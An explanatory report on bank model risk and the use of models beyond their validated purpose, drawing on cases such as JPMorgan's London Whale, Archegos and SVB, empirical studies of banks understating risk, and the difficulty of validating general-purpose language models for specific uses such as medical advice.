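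The modellers were mostly talking about using copulas to trade CDOs of corporate debt. One known defect was that the formula needed a different correlation for each tranche of the same pool. The modellers kept using it because their banks' accountants and risk controllers accepted it. If a bank sold a ten-year deal for $100 million and the standard model valued it at $95 million, the traders could count the $5 million as profit immediately and get bonuses on it. With an unfamiliar model, they might have had to spread the profit over ten years. Their banks also lost money on these trades, sometimes a billion dollars, but not enough to threaten the banks' survival.

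Some people on the mortgage side deliberately exploited the rating models. Two interviewees had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding pools that would still earn a large top-rated tranche. Because the riskiest securities usually have the highest yields, the programs were in effect searching for risks the models missed.

### JPMorgan's halved risk figure

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits the bank hadn't lent out. To protect the bank against a wave of defaults, it also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank measured the portfolio's risk partly by its value-at-risk (VaR), which here meant the daily loss the portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 20.

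In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk (VaR) limit. Senior managers approved a temporary increase, partly because a new model was about to replace the old one. At the end of the month the CIO began using the new model, and its VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to a March 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The new model caused the drop, since the traders hadn't cut their positions. The portfolio then kept growing, from a net size of $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. By the end of 2012 it had lost at least $6.2 billion.

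The bank's task force published its findings in January 2013. The new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff had to copy and paste data between them, according to passages quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. The bank's model reviewers noticed this but approved the model on the understanding that the CIO would automate the process, which it never did. A week before the approval, a trader told the model's developer to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The task force found some evidence that the pressure hurried the review.

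To measure how much a rate had changed, one of the spreadsheets divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates, when it should have divided by their average. Because the sum is twice the average, every change looked half as large as it was. The task force thought this had probably lowered the VaR but couldn't determine by how much. In May 2012 the bank returned to the old model and restated the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter as $129 million instead of $67 million.

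This was mostly a case of a bad model that the bank approved too quickly. The developer had built it for this portfolio, so there was little scope creep. The task force found that the software ran one calculation on a setting the reviewers hadn't approved, but the effect was small. A more serious problem was that VaR describes ordinary trading days, and a portfolio this large would be hard to sell without moving the market against the bank. The lower VaR gave the bank room under its limit to take more of this risk, which VaR didn't measure well.

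The reviewers should have caught the mistake by running the old and new models on the same positions for several weeks and making someone explain why the new figure was half the old one. They could also have made the approval expire if the CIO hadn't automated the spreadsheets by a fixed date.

Still, a correct VaR might not have prevented the loss. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, so managers had plenty of other signs of trouble. JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) conceded that the CIO's judgement, execution and escalation had been poor, and that scrutiny hadn't kept pace with the portfolio's complexity.

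### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Managers at the Swiss bank Credit Suisse didn't act on a roughly correct warning from the bank's risk model. Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of the former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, used swaps with several banks, including Credit Suisse, to make huge bets on a few companies' shares. In these swaps, the bank pays the client for any rise in the share price, and the client pays the bank for any fall. The client also deposits cash, called margin, with the bank in case the client can't pay. When the shares fell in March 2021, Archegos defaulted. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion, and its board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to find out why.

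One of Credit Suisse's controls was a limit on its estimated loss if Archegos defaulted in a market crash. On 16 July 2020 the estimate was more than $600 million, over 240% of the limit, according to the bank's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021). Six days later it was $828 million. Archegos was over the limit almost every week until it defaulted eight months later. A committee that oversaw the bank's riskiest clients discussed Archegos in September 2020 and again in March 2021.

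Credit Suisse had already gained the right to end the swaps when the value of Archegos's investments fell from about $3.5 billion to $2 billion between February and April 2020. Risk managers asked the business side, which earned revenue from Archegos, whether it was still happy with the margin. It said yes, and the swaps continued. The bank's revenue from Archegos in 2020 was less than $20 million, and its loss was at least 275 times that amount.

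The margin terms come closest to scope creep in this case. In 2017 Archegos avoided an extra charge for betting mainly in one direction by arguing that its bets against shares in one account offset its bets on them in another, according to The Trade's *Scathing report highlights internal failures relating to Archegos at Credit Suisse*. In 2019 the bank cut its standard margin on swaps to 7.5%, after Archegos said rival banks charged less. Such terms depend on what a client holds, so the bank needed to reconsider them as the portfolio changed.

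The bank also fixed the margin in dollars at the start of each swap. Suppose Archegos bets $100 million on a share and deposits $7.5 million as margin. If the share price doubles, the position is worth $200 million, but the deposit is still $7.5 million, or 3.75% of that. A 15% fall then costs Archegos $30 million. If it can't pay, the bank is $22.5 million short, compared with $7.5 million if the same percentage fall had come at the start.

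In August 2020, software engineers at the bank proposed a change that would have let it raise the margin on these swaps from time to time. The change would have cost $150,000, and nobody approved it. According to *Risk.net*'s article *Archegos report details margin failings at Credit Suisse*, this change and margins that rose with the risk could have saved $3 billion.

Better validation of the exposure model would probably have made little difference, because staff already knew that Archegos was far over its limit. The bank failed to enforce that limit by making the business reduce the position. The risk department had also lost 40% of its managing directors in the investment bank since 2019, which probably made it harder to challenge the business.

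### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumption

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology companies, ignored a warning from its model and then changed the model. Its managers pursued growth without adequate controls, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). When interest rates were low, the bank put much of a large inflow of new deposits into long-term securities, which lost value when rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

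One of SVB's interest rate models estimated how a rise in rates would change the economic value of its equity, which is the value of its assets minus what it owed. The result depends heavily on how long customers leave their money in the bank. If rates rise, a deposit that pays little interest is a cheap source of money, and the bank gains more the longer it stays.

A hypothetical bank has $100 billion of assets, $92 billion of deposits and a policy that a two-point rise in interest rates may reduce its equity value by no more than 30%. Its assets have a duration of four years, so each one-point rise in rates lowers their value by about 4%.

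| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on assets | Gain on deposits | Loss of equity value | Within the 30% limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | $8.0 billion | $3.7 billion | $4.3 billion (54%) | No |
| 3.5 years | $8.0 billion | $6.4 billion | $1.6 billion (20%) | Yes |

In the second row, the bank meets its limit without selling any bonds. SVB did something similar. It had broken its limit on this measure on and off since 2017, and in April 2022 it reduced the measured risk by assuming that its deposits would last longer. In its April 2023 review, the Federal Reserve criticised the bank for dealing with the breach by changing its assumptions instead of reducing the risk. During the same period, the bank removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates.

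Assuming a longer duration for deposits can be a legitimate correction if customers do leave their money for longer, but SVB had little reason to be confident of that. It had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, so much of its money came from recent deposits, and technology companies were beginning to spend their cash. To the extent that the bank judged these deposits by how earlier ones had behaved, it was using the model on a population that had changed, which is a form of scope creep. The bigger failure, though, was ignoring the correct warning that the model had produced under its original assumptions.

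An independent validator should have rejected the new assumption unless there was good evidence for it, especially since it cured a breach. A bank can make this easier by reporting the result under both the old and new assumptions for a year, so its board can see how much of the improvement is real.

The Federal Reserve's supervisors were a second check on SVB, but they were slow to act. They rated its management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 despite repeatedly noting weaknesses in its risk management, and they rated its liquidity, or ability to meet withdrawals, as strong. They formally told the bank that its interest rate simulations were unreliable in November 2022, about four months before it failed.

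### Credit files outside lending

Consumer credit files differ from the other cases because people outside the lender use them for a new purpose. Lenders report their customers' payments to credit bureaus, and insurers and employers buy reports from the bureaus. A bank can list every internal user of a credit score and cut off any it hasn't approved, but it can't control how a car insurer uses information from the same file.

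Insurers test their own credit-based scores against claims, so using credit history to price insurance has at least had something like the review a bank does before extending a model to a new use. State insurance regulators in the United States can also restrict the practice, and California doesn't allow credit history in car insurance prices.

Much of the objection to these scores is about fairness. Kiviat (2019), in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices*, studied why policymakers resisted them. According to a summary by The Society Pages, a sociology website, lawmakers objected when a score penalised people for something that wasn't bad behaviour, not because the scores were mysterious. Some therefore proposed exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse or child. An insurer's validators wouldn't raise this objection, because a score can still predict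 claims well for people who fell behind on their bills after a spouse died.

*Credit Reporting's Vicious Cycles*, a law review article, accepts that credit reports may help predict insurance costs, but argues that they seem to show only that someone's finances are unstable. Charging that person more then makes their finances less stable, which is the feedback Rona-Tas described.

Hiring is a much clearer case of use without validation. In 2010, a representative of the credit bureau TransUnion told Oregon legislators that the company had no research linking credit reports to job performance or fraud. Employers normally get a version of the report without a score, so there is no formula to test. They must decide for themselves what a missed payment implies about a future accountant or shop assistant. In *The art of deciding with data*, Kiviat interviewed people who hire staff and found that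 they often imagined the story behind a report and judged the applicant on that story. Two employers could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same file.

US law permits this use anyway. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lists employment and insurance among the purposes for which a bureau may supply a report. The list resembles the approved uses in a bank's model inventory, but nobody has to show that the report works for a purpose before that purpose is listed. The employer needs the applicant's written permission, which is a weak safeguard for someone who needs the job.

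### What known disasters leave out

The 2011 guidance covered both JPMorgan's main bank, which the OCC supervised, and SVB, which the Federal Reserve supervised. In September 2013, the OCC fined JPMorgan $300 million for unsafe or unsound practices that included inadequate development and implementation of models. Credit Suisse is a mixed case because the Federal Reserve supervised its US operations, but its main exposure to Archegos was in Britain, where SS1/23 didn't yet apply. The mortgage losses came before 2011, and the guidance has never covered insurers or ordinary employers.

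The guidance didn't stop two covered banks from misusing models, but these cases are weak evidence of how well it worked overall. If a validator at another bank used the guidance to block a dangerous model in 2012, there was no loss and no public report.

The cases also can't show how dangerous scope creep is, because reports on disasters don't measure how common it is at banks without large losses. Suppose investigators found it in 4 of 20 large banking losses, or 20%. If 20% of banks without large losses also had scope creep, it would be no more common among the failures than elsewhere. If only 2% did, it would be ten times as common among the failures, and supervisors should worry a lot more.

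Documented cases also over-represent sudden, enormous losses. A bank that loses $2 million by scoring students with the wrong model won't commission a 165-page report, and a job applicant rejected over an old medical bill may never learn why. Scope creep could therefore be a minor cause of spectacular failures and still do a lot of harm through many small ones.

The people who wrote the reports also had their own interests. JPMorgan's task force consisted of the bank's managers, Credit Suisse paid for its investigation, and the Federal Reserve was reviewing its own supervision of SVB. All three reports were still harshly critical, and the Senate inquiry is an outside check on JPMorgan's account. Hindsight is harder to correct for, because only 29 of the 114 interviews behind the two copula papers took place before the crisis, and the other cases rely mostly on emails, minutes and memories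 that investigators examined after they knew which warnings had mattered.

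## What studies and supervisory reviews show

Researchers have avoided the bias in disaster reports by comparing large numbers of loans or banks, regardless of outcome. Four well-known studies found that models became unreliable once people had a reason to behave differently. None of the four counts cases of scope creep. The studies of American mortgages and German company loans come closest, because the model's setting or use changed in both. The studies of shared corporate loans and trading risk mostly show that banks short of capital are tempted to skew the results of a model they are using as approved.

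### Mortgage models after lenders began selling their loans

*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009), a draft of an article published in 2015, tested whether a model of mortgage default built in one lending climate would work in another. It used data on US subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006, when the share of new subprime loans that lenders sold to investors rose from about 30% to almost 85%. The researchers fitted a model to loans made from 1997 to 2000, using facts such as the borrower's credit score, the interest rate and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. They then used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. The model predicted that about 6% of the loans made in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did.

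Their explanation is that lenders stopped collecting information that investors couldn't verify, such as whether an applicant was about to lose their job. A lender that keeps a loan wants to know this, but investors won't pay for it, so a lender that sells its loans has little reason to find out. Interest rates fit this account. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in the rates lenders charged in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. Borrowers with the same model inputs had become riskier as a group.

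Falling house prices are the main alternative explanation. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the actual and predicted default rates.

| Year of loan | Model fitted once, to 1997–2000 loans | Model refitted each year | Refitted, with later house prices included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

House prices clearly mattered, but about half of the refitted model's error remained after allowing for them. This was a demanding test, because the researchers gave the model house prices from the two years after each loan, which no lender could have known. House prices can't explain the errors on loans made up to 2004, since national prices didn't fall over the following two years. In the same kind of test on loans made with little paperwork in 1999 and 2000, the average error was close to zero.

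The evidence for a link to loan sales is weaker because the data don't show how many loans each lender sold. It rests on timing and on the errors being largest where private information matters most, such as for borrowers with low scores.

Refitting the model every year removed about 40% of the error, which gives some support for regular reviews. A bank at the time would have done less well, because the refitted model for 2005 uses loans made in 2004, and nobody knew their full two-year outcomes until 2006.

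This is scope creep only in the broad sense of the 2011 guidance, because the market changed while the model's purpose stayed the same. The researchers also built the model themselves, making it similar to one that Standard & Poor's used. Their result shows what can happen to a model when the market changes, but they didn't test any bank's controls.

### A new use for German banks' ratings

In 2007 new international rules allowed German banks to calculate capital requirements from their own estimates of default risk. Supervisors approved one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some ratings that affected its capital requirements and others that didn't. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used this gradual approval to study how using ratings to set capital requirements affected the ratings themselves. Its data came from the German central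 bank's register of large loans for 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 had adopted the new approach.

The researchers compared two of these banks' estimates of the chance that the same company would default within a year. Both banks lent to the company in the same year, but only one bank's estimate helped set its capital requirement. That bank's estimate was 22% to 29% lower, enough to reduce the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

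In every year of the study, the lower estimates in the ratings that affected capital predicted fewer defaults than occurred, while the banks' other ratings were about right or slightly too cautious. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose ratings affected capital, an average of 8.8% against 7.9% on the others, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. The errors were largest among the borrowers rated safest, where a small change in the rating saves the most capital.

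| Reported chance of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of those predicted | Capital per €100 lent, from reported risk | Capital per €100 lent, from actual defaults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The researchers roughly estimate that using actual default rates would have required €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the unsecured part of these loans.

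These models had been through most of the controls a supervisor could ask for. The banks had used them internally for at least three years, and supervisors had examined and approved them. The banks also had to validate them every year and correct estimates that didn't match actual defaults. The approved models ranked borrowers better than those still awaiting approval, so a validator who checked only the ranking would have been satisfied, as with the small business card.

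The problem was mainly in new lending. Banks don't seem to have lowered the ratings of existing customers once a portfolio was approved, a change that supervisors might have noticed. By 2010, ratings on loans made in the year after the rules changed understated defaults by about one percentage point more than ratings on loans made the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had less reason to record unfavourable impressions of a borrower, such as doubts about its managers, once doing so raised the amount of capital they had to hold.

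The supervisors had agreed to the new use, so this wasn't scope creep. Still, it is probably the best evidence on extending a model's use, and it is discouraging. Three years of good results in lending decisions didn't show how well the ratings would perform once they also determined capital, because the new use changed what people put into them.

The main doubt is that supervisors didn't choose portfolios at random. Banks started with the models they had the most data for, and may have pushed for early approval of those that happened to be optimistic. Comparing estimates for the same company removes differences between borrowers but not all differences between models. Behn and colleagues partly address this by looking only at ratings that already affected capital. Among these, banks with less capital gave the same company lower estimates in the same year, and the order of approval can't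 easily explain that.

### Banks short of capital

Two American studies, one of loans and one of trading, also found lower risk estimates at the banks that needed them most. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) examined syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. It used confidential reports that 15 very large banks made to US supervisors between 2010 and 2013, covering 14,870 loans. Because the banks rated the same loan at the same time, the researchers could compare each estimate with the group's median.

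Banks with less capital reported lower risk. Banks with little capital estimated the chance of default at as much as one percentage point below the estimates of banks with plenty. For a typical loan, a gap that large could change risk-weighted assets by 33%. With $10 billion of risk-weighted assets and a capital requirement of 8%, that changes required capital by about $260 million.

Plosser and Santos found that the pattern held within the same bank as its capital rose and fell. They checked this because a bank's optimism could explain both its thin capital and its low estimates. The pattern was also stronger for private companies, whose finances are harder for outsiders to check. Estimates from banks short of capital explained less of the interest rates on the loans those banks arranged, so the banks were probably pricing loans on information they left out of their reports.

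The study doesn't show which banks' estimates were right, because it compared them with each other rather than with later defaults. Some banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates didn't yet determine their capital. Banks can also disagree honestly. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, traces disagreement to differences in models and private information as well as incentives.

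Model estimates are easier to compare with outcomes in trading, because a bank learns the next day whether its loss exceeded its model's estimate. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted how often large American, Canadian and European banks lost more than their reported value-at-risk, the loss they should exceed on one trading day in 100. A quarter with 63 trading days should therefore have 0.63 breaches on average, but the average across 497 quarterly reports from 2002 to 2013 was 0.54.

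That average would pass most validation tests, but the breaches were concentrated in the financial crisis. The banks had 0.09 breaches a quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the crisis and 0.15 afterwards. Breaches also followed falls in capital. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more breaches during that quarter, an increase equal to about twice the usual number.

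A bank in trouble might just have a bad model, since the same shock could drain its capital and make its old data misleading. To separate this from deliberate understatement of risk, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules. A bank faces no penalty for up to four breaches in a year, but a fifth brings closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge. Having already incurred much of the penalty, the bank then has less to lose from further breaches. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. Model quality is unlikely to differ that much between banks with four breaches and banks with five, although those with five probably do have slightly worse models.

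The penalty may be too small to deter a bank from underreporting its risk. Under these rules, the capital charge was three times value-at-risk, rising to four times after ten breaches. A bank with a true value-at-risk of $100 million should hold $300 million. If it reports $50 million, it holds $150 million at first and $200 million at the maximum penalty. Underreporting therefore reduces the capital it must hold, unless supervisors withdraw their approval of the model.

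Banks can also lower their reported trading risk by their choice of method. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk varied systematically with how a bank ran its simulations and how much past data it used, and that banks with little equity chose less conservative methods. Each choice might be defensible on its own, so validators would learn more by asking when the bank changed its method and how much capital it had at the time.

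### What supervisors found

Supervisors can inspect banks' internal models, which most researchers can't. The largest published review is the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), which began in 2016 and covered the models that large euro-area banks use to calculate their capital. Inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and recorded more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them severe. In the investigations of retail and small business loan models, they found at least one severe problem with default estimates in 67% of cases and with estimates of the loss after a default in 95%.

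The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, but 74% of its 253 decisions contained at least one limitation, such as barring a model from certain portfolios or requiring more cautious estimates. The ECB estimated that these limitations, together with the model changes it approved, would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the investigated models by 12%, or about €275 billion. At a capital requirement of 8%, banks would need roughly €22 billion more capital.

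These figures are a good argument for outside inspection. They don't show how often banks used models beyond their validated uses, because the ECB doesn't separate limitations that narrowed a model's use from those that only adjusted its numbers. Some findings also reflected old differences between national rules or unclear guidance, so not all 5,800 were mistakes by banks.

A separate part of the review covered governance at 55 banks. The ECB recorded 639 departures from its view of good practice, and the largest group, 132, concerned model use. The most common problem in that group was underuse, which is nearly the opposite of scope creep. Two thirds of the banks weren't using their capital models' estimates in some processes where the rules encourage it, especially debt collection. The hypothetical bank that bars its collections team from using the card score would have looked too strict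 by this measure.

The findings on model changes are more relevant. Most of the banks had no fully formal process for re-rating borrowers after extending or materially changing a model, and some had no consistent way to classify extensions. Since the category determines whether a bank needs permission, a bank without a consistent method could start a new use without seeking the permission it needed.

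The ECB thought weak governance distorted capital figures less than banks' modelling choices did, but acknowledged that it couldn't demonstrate this. Even with inspectors in dozens of banks, it could count governance failures but couldn't measure their effects.

British supervisors have published less detail. In its 2025 review of how firms govern AI models, the PRA found that firms usually based how often they monitored a model on its tier, but generally set no numerical limits that would trigger action. It considered monitoring too infrequent for AI models and warned that checks every six months may be too slow for models that recalibrate themselves. It suggested that firms approve a fallback model in advance and have a way to switch the AI model off in extreme cases.

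The PRA also tested popular methods for explaining which inputs drive a machine-learning model. These methods can rank inputs wrongly when the inputs are correlated, as income and existing debt often are. A validator who uses such a ranking to decide whether a model suits a new group of customers could therefore examine the wrong traits.

Other British statements suggest the problems continue but do not give their scale. In September 2025 the PRA told lenders that model risk in their loan-loss accounting "remains elevated", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA Dear CFO letter thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 ECL* (2025). The Bank of England's *International banks supervision 2026 priorities* tells firms with known shortcomings in model risk management to prioritise fixing them.

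Supervisors have had similar trouble with their own models. The Federal Reserve runs yearly stress tests, which estimate how large banks would fare in a severe recession. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Federal Reserve managed the risk in its individual stress-test models but not in the system they form together, and recommended that it test how uncertain the system's final results were. The Federal Reserve had already told banks, in its 2011 guidance, to consider how their models interact. The audit is ten years old, so it is weak evidence about today's stress tests, but it shows that even the agency that wrote the guidance could check each model separately and leave the risk of the combined system unmanaged.

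### What nobody has counted

No public source reports how often banks use models for purposes they haven't approved. US examiners may know a good deal, but their findings on individual banks are confidential. Even Plosser and Santos, who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and had access to supervisory data, couldn't name the banks in their study.

Industry surveys measure how much checking banks do, not how often it stops a misuse. Deloitte, for example, found that banks validate 39% of their models every year. Asking banks to report unapproved uses wouldn't solve this, because the figures, like those on inventories, would depend on how hard each bank looked. A bank that found a fifth of its 100 unapproved uses would report 20, and would look better than a bank that found three quarters of its 40 and reported 30.

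Researchers also can't compare similar banks with and without the 2011 guidance, because it applied to nearly all large US banks from the same day. Comparing the years before and after 2011 doesn't help much either, since banks were recovering from the financial crisis and adapting to many other new rules.

The 2026 guidance may allow a better test, because large US groups that also answer to the PRA have more reason to keep strict controls than purely domestic banks. Supervisors could take 20 banks of each kind, pick 150 decisions at random from each bank, and check which model produced the figure behind each decision and whether the bank had approved the model for that purpose. If 2% of decisions at the PRA-supervised groups and 4% at the domestic banks relied on an unapproved use, supervisors would find about 60 and 120 cases. Misuse clusters within banks, so a few banks with many cases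 could distort the result, and the two groups differ in other ways. The evidence would still be far better than any published so far.

### Cost and delay

Banks complain that model governance is expensive and slow. The German study supports them on cost, with Behn and colleagues noting that many banks had more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, all needing constant validation, and that only the largest banks could afford this.

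The new approach favours large banks because much of its cost is fixed. In the study, loans under the new approach had risk weights about 12 percentage points lower, which reduces the capital a bank needs by about 1% of the amount lent. If equity costs a bank eight percentage points a year more than borrowing, the lower capital requirement saves it €800,000 a year for each €1 billion of loans. A modelling and validation programme costing €5 million a year would then pay for itself only above about €6 billion of loans. The 45 banks in the study that adopted the approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to the rest.

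Supervisory approval can also be slow. German supervisors didn't have enough staff to examine all the models at once, so some banks had to wait. Banks across the EU later faced a similar queue for permission, which delayed repairs to models with known faults. After the ECB's review, banks had more than a year to make most of the required corrections, and inspectors had to judge whether the work was adequate.

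The reply is that weak checks also have costs, which may fall on other people. The German banks' savings came partly from understating risk, and if a bank fails as a result, some of the loss falls on depositors, deposit insurers or taxpayers. A bank that weighs the cost of validation only against its own savings will therefore validate too little. This argument is strongest for capital models, where the bank gains directly from underestimating risk, and much weaker for a model that chooses who receives advertisements.

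Delaying a model to validate it sometimes costs more than it saves. Suppose a new fraud model would reduce a bank's losses by $2 million a year and validation takes six months, so waiting costs $1 million. If there is a 10% chance that the model has a fault that would cost $15 million, the expected damage is $1.5 million, and validation is worth the wait if it catches at least two thirds of such faults. If the chance is 5%, the expected damage is $750,000, and even perfect validation isn't worth the wait. The bank would then do better to start using the model on a small share of transactions while validating it.

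Because complex models are costly to check, Behn and colleagues think simpler rules that leave banks less discretion may work better, since supervisors can enforce them. A bank can apply the same reasoning to its own models. The PRA advises firms to weigh accuracy against complexity and reliability, and notes that an established technique may be the better choice where machine learning improves performance only slightly. A simple scorecard may be worth a small loss of accuracy if validators can check it in a week and spot when another department starts using it for something else.

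## Why general-purpose AI has no single use to validate

A bank can validate its credit card scorecard because the scorecard has one use. Suppose the bank also buys access to a large language model, an AI model that produces text in response to a typed request, or prompt. The bank gives staff a chat window and approves the model for drafting replies to customers' complaints. Several of the steps used to validate the scorecard do not work for the language model.

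### Where the bank method stops fitting

**The developer had no particular purpose in mind.** The Federal Reserve says in its 2026 text that effective model development starts with a clear statement of purpose, which helps developers choose data and tests. The scorecard's builders wanted to predict default within twelve months, so validators know to compare the builders' sample with current applicants. The language model's developer wanted it to handle almost any request. Its training text isn't a sample of complaints or of any other group the bank could compare with its own customers.

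**Text and actions are harder to score than estimates.** A language model calculates the probability of each possible next piece of text. Checking those probabilities would show how well the model predicts text, but someone has to read the bank's letters to find out whether they promise refunds the bank doesn't owe. If reviewers read 300 letters and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1%, which would mean 40 bad letters a month at a bank that sends 4,000. The same prompt can also produce different replies on different days.

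An agent's output may be a payment or a change to a customer's account, so a mistake can do harm before anyone reviews it. Agents also pass work to one another, and *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion essay in American Banker, warns that this spreads errors. Suppose five agents handle a loan file in turn and each is right 98% of the time. If their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the finished file is right only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), even though each agent did well in its own test.

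**A new use needs only a new prompt.** The collections team had to obtain the card scores before it could misuse them, but a loan officer with access to the chat tool can paste in an application and ask whether to approve it. The access log shows only that an approved user opened an approved tool, so the bank has to read the prompts to notice the new use.

The scorecard stays at version 3 until the bank changes it, but AI developers update their models on their own schedule. If the developer updates the model four times a year and rechecking a use takes 50 hours, a bank with 40 uses needs 8,000 hours a year to recheck them all after each update, which is the work of more than four full-time staff.

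Some of the old method still applies. The 2011 guidance noted that vendors often design models with a range of capabilities, and it told banks to validate their own use of them. The bank need only test the language model on complaint letters, using its own prompt, staff and past complaints. That takes work, so the bank would rather rely on the model's general test results.

### Medical advice from chatbots

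The best evidence that general test results don't show whether a model is fit for a particular use comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a study led from Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 British adults to imagine falling ill at home. Each person got one or two of ten written scenarios and had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions they thought relevant.

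Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three AI models or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They collected 600 responses from each group.

| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
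| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

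The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did about equally well at choosing a level of care.

Much of the loss happened in the conversation. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out important information, and only seven of those participants supplied more symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

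Standard tests didn't predict any of this. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient as a substitute for recruiting people. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did well on different scenarios than real people did.

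The study is limited because its participants weren't actually ill, the conditions were common, and the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, using models much weaker than today's. But those models could name a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full scenario. Better medical knowledge could hardly have raised that figure, and most of the loss in accuracy came afterwards. Newer models may well be better at asking questions and explaining answers, but another exam score wouldn't measure that.

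Later evidence on newer products is mixed. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, in which it recommended care that was too slow in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases suited to home care. Its advice in borderline cases also changed when friends or relatives played down the symptoms, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). The researchers used written cases rather than having people use the tool, so this wasn't a repeat of the Oxford study.

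Doctors seem to benefit more from these models than patients do. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model's help. When the model's answer included a supporting source, they accepted correct advice more often (77% of the time instead of 34%) but resisted wrong advice less often (35% instead of 92%).

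Whether those citations help depends on the use. Suppose a doctor and the model disagree on 100 cases, and in each case one of them is right.

| Who is right | Correct final answers without a supporting citation | With one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model in 80 cases, doctor in 20 | 46 | 69 |
| Model in 40 cases, doctor in 60 | 69 | 52 |

The same feature adds 23 correct answers in one setting and removes 17 in the other. A test of the model alone would measure how often it is right, but not how the doctor reacts.

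The results of trials of doctors using language models have also varied. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports an average benefit, the size of which depends on the model, the study design and the type of case. A more useful test for a hospital is one like *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Ferrera and colleagues, 2026), in which Google's medical AI interviewed real patients before urgent care appointments. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that patients were better off, but it tested the system on the patients and the task it was meant for.

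People don't wait for such tests before asking chatbots about their health. In a 2026 poll cited by *CARE-Bench*, 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to decide whether to see a doctor or other provider. That is about 13% of all adults, and many of them were presumably using a general chatbot that nobody had cleared for that purpose.

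### The US exclusion and the argument over it

US bank regulators responded to the mismatch by leaving generative and agentic AI out of the 2026 guidance. The only reason given in the footnote is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave another reason in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, which was that supervisors had gradually extended the old guidance beyond its original purpose.

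Another opinion essay, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, defends the exclusion on practical grounds. It argues that validation before deployment is "nearly impossible" when vendors keep updating a model and staff keep finding new uses for it, so banks must manage the boundaries continuously.

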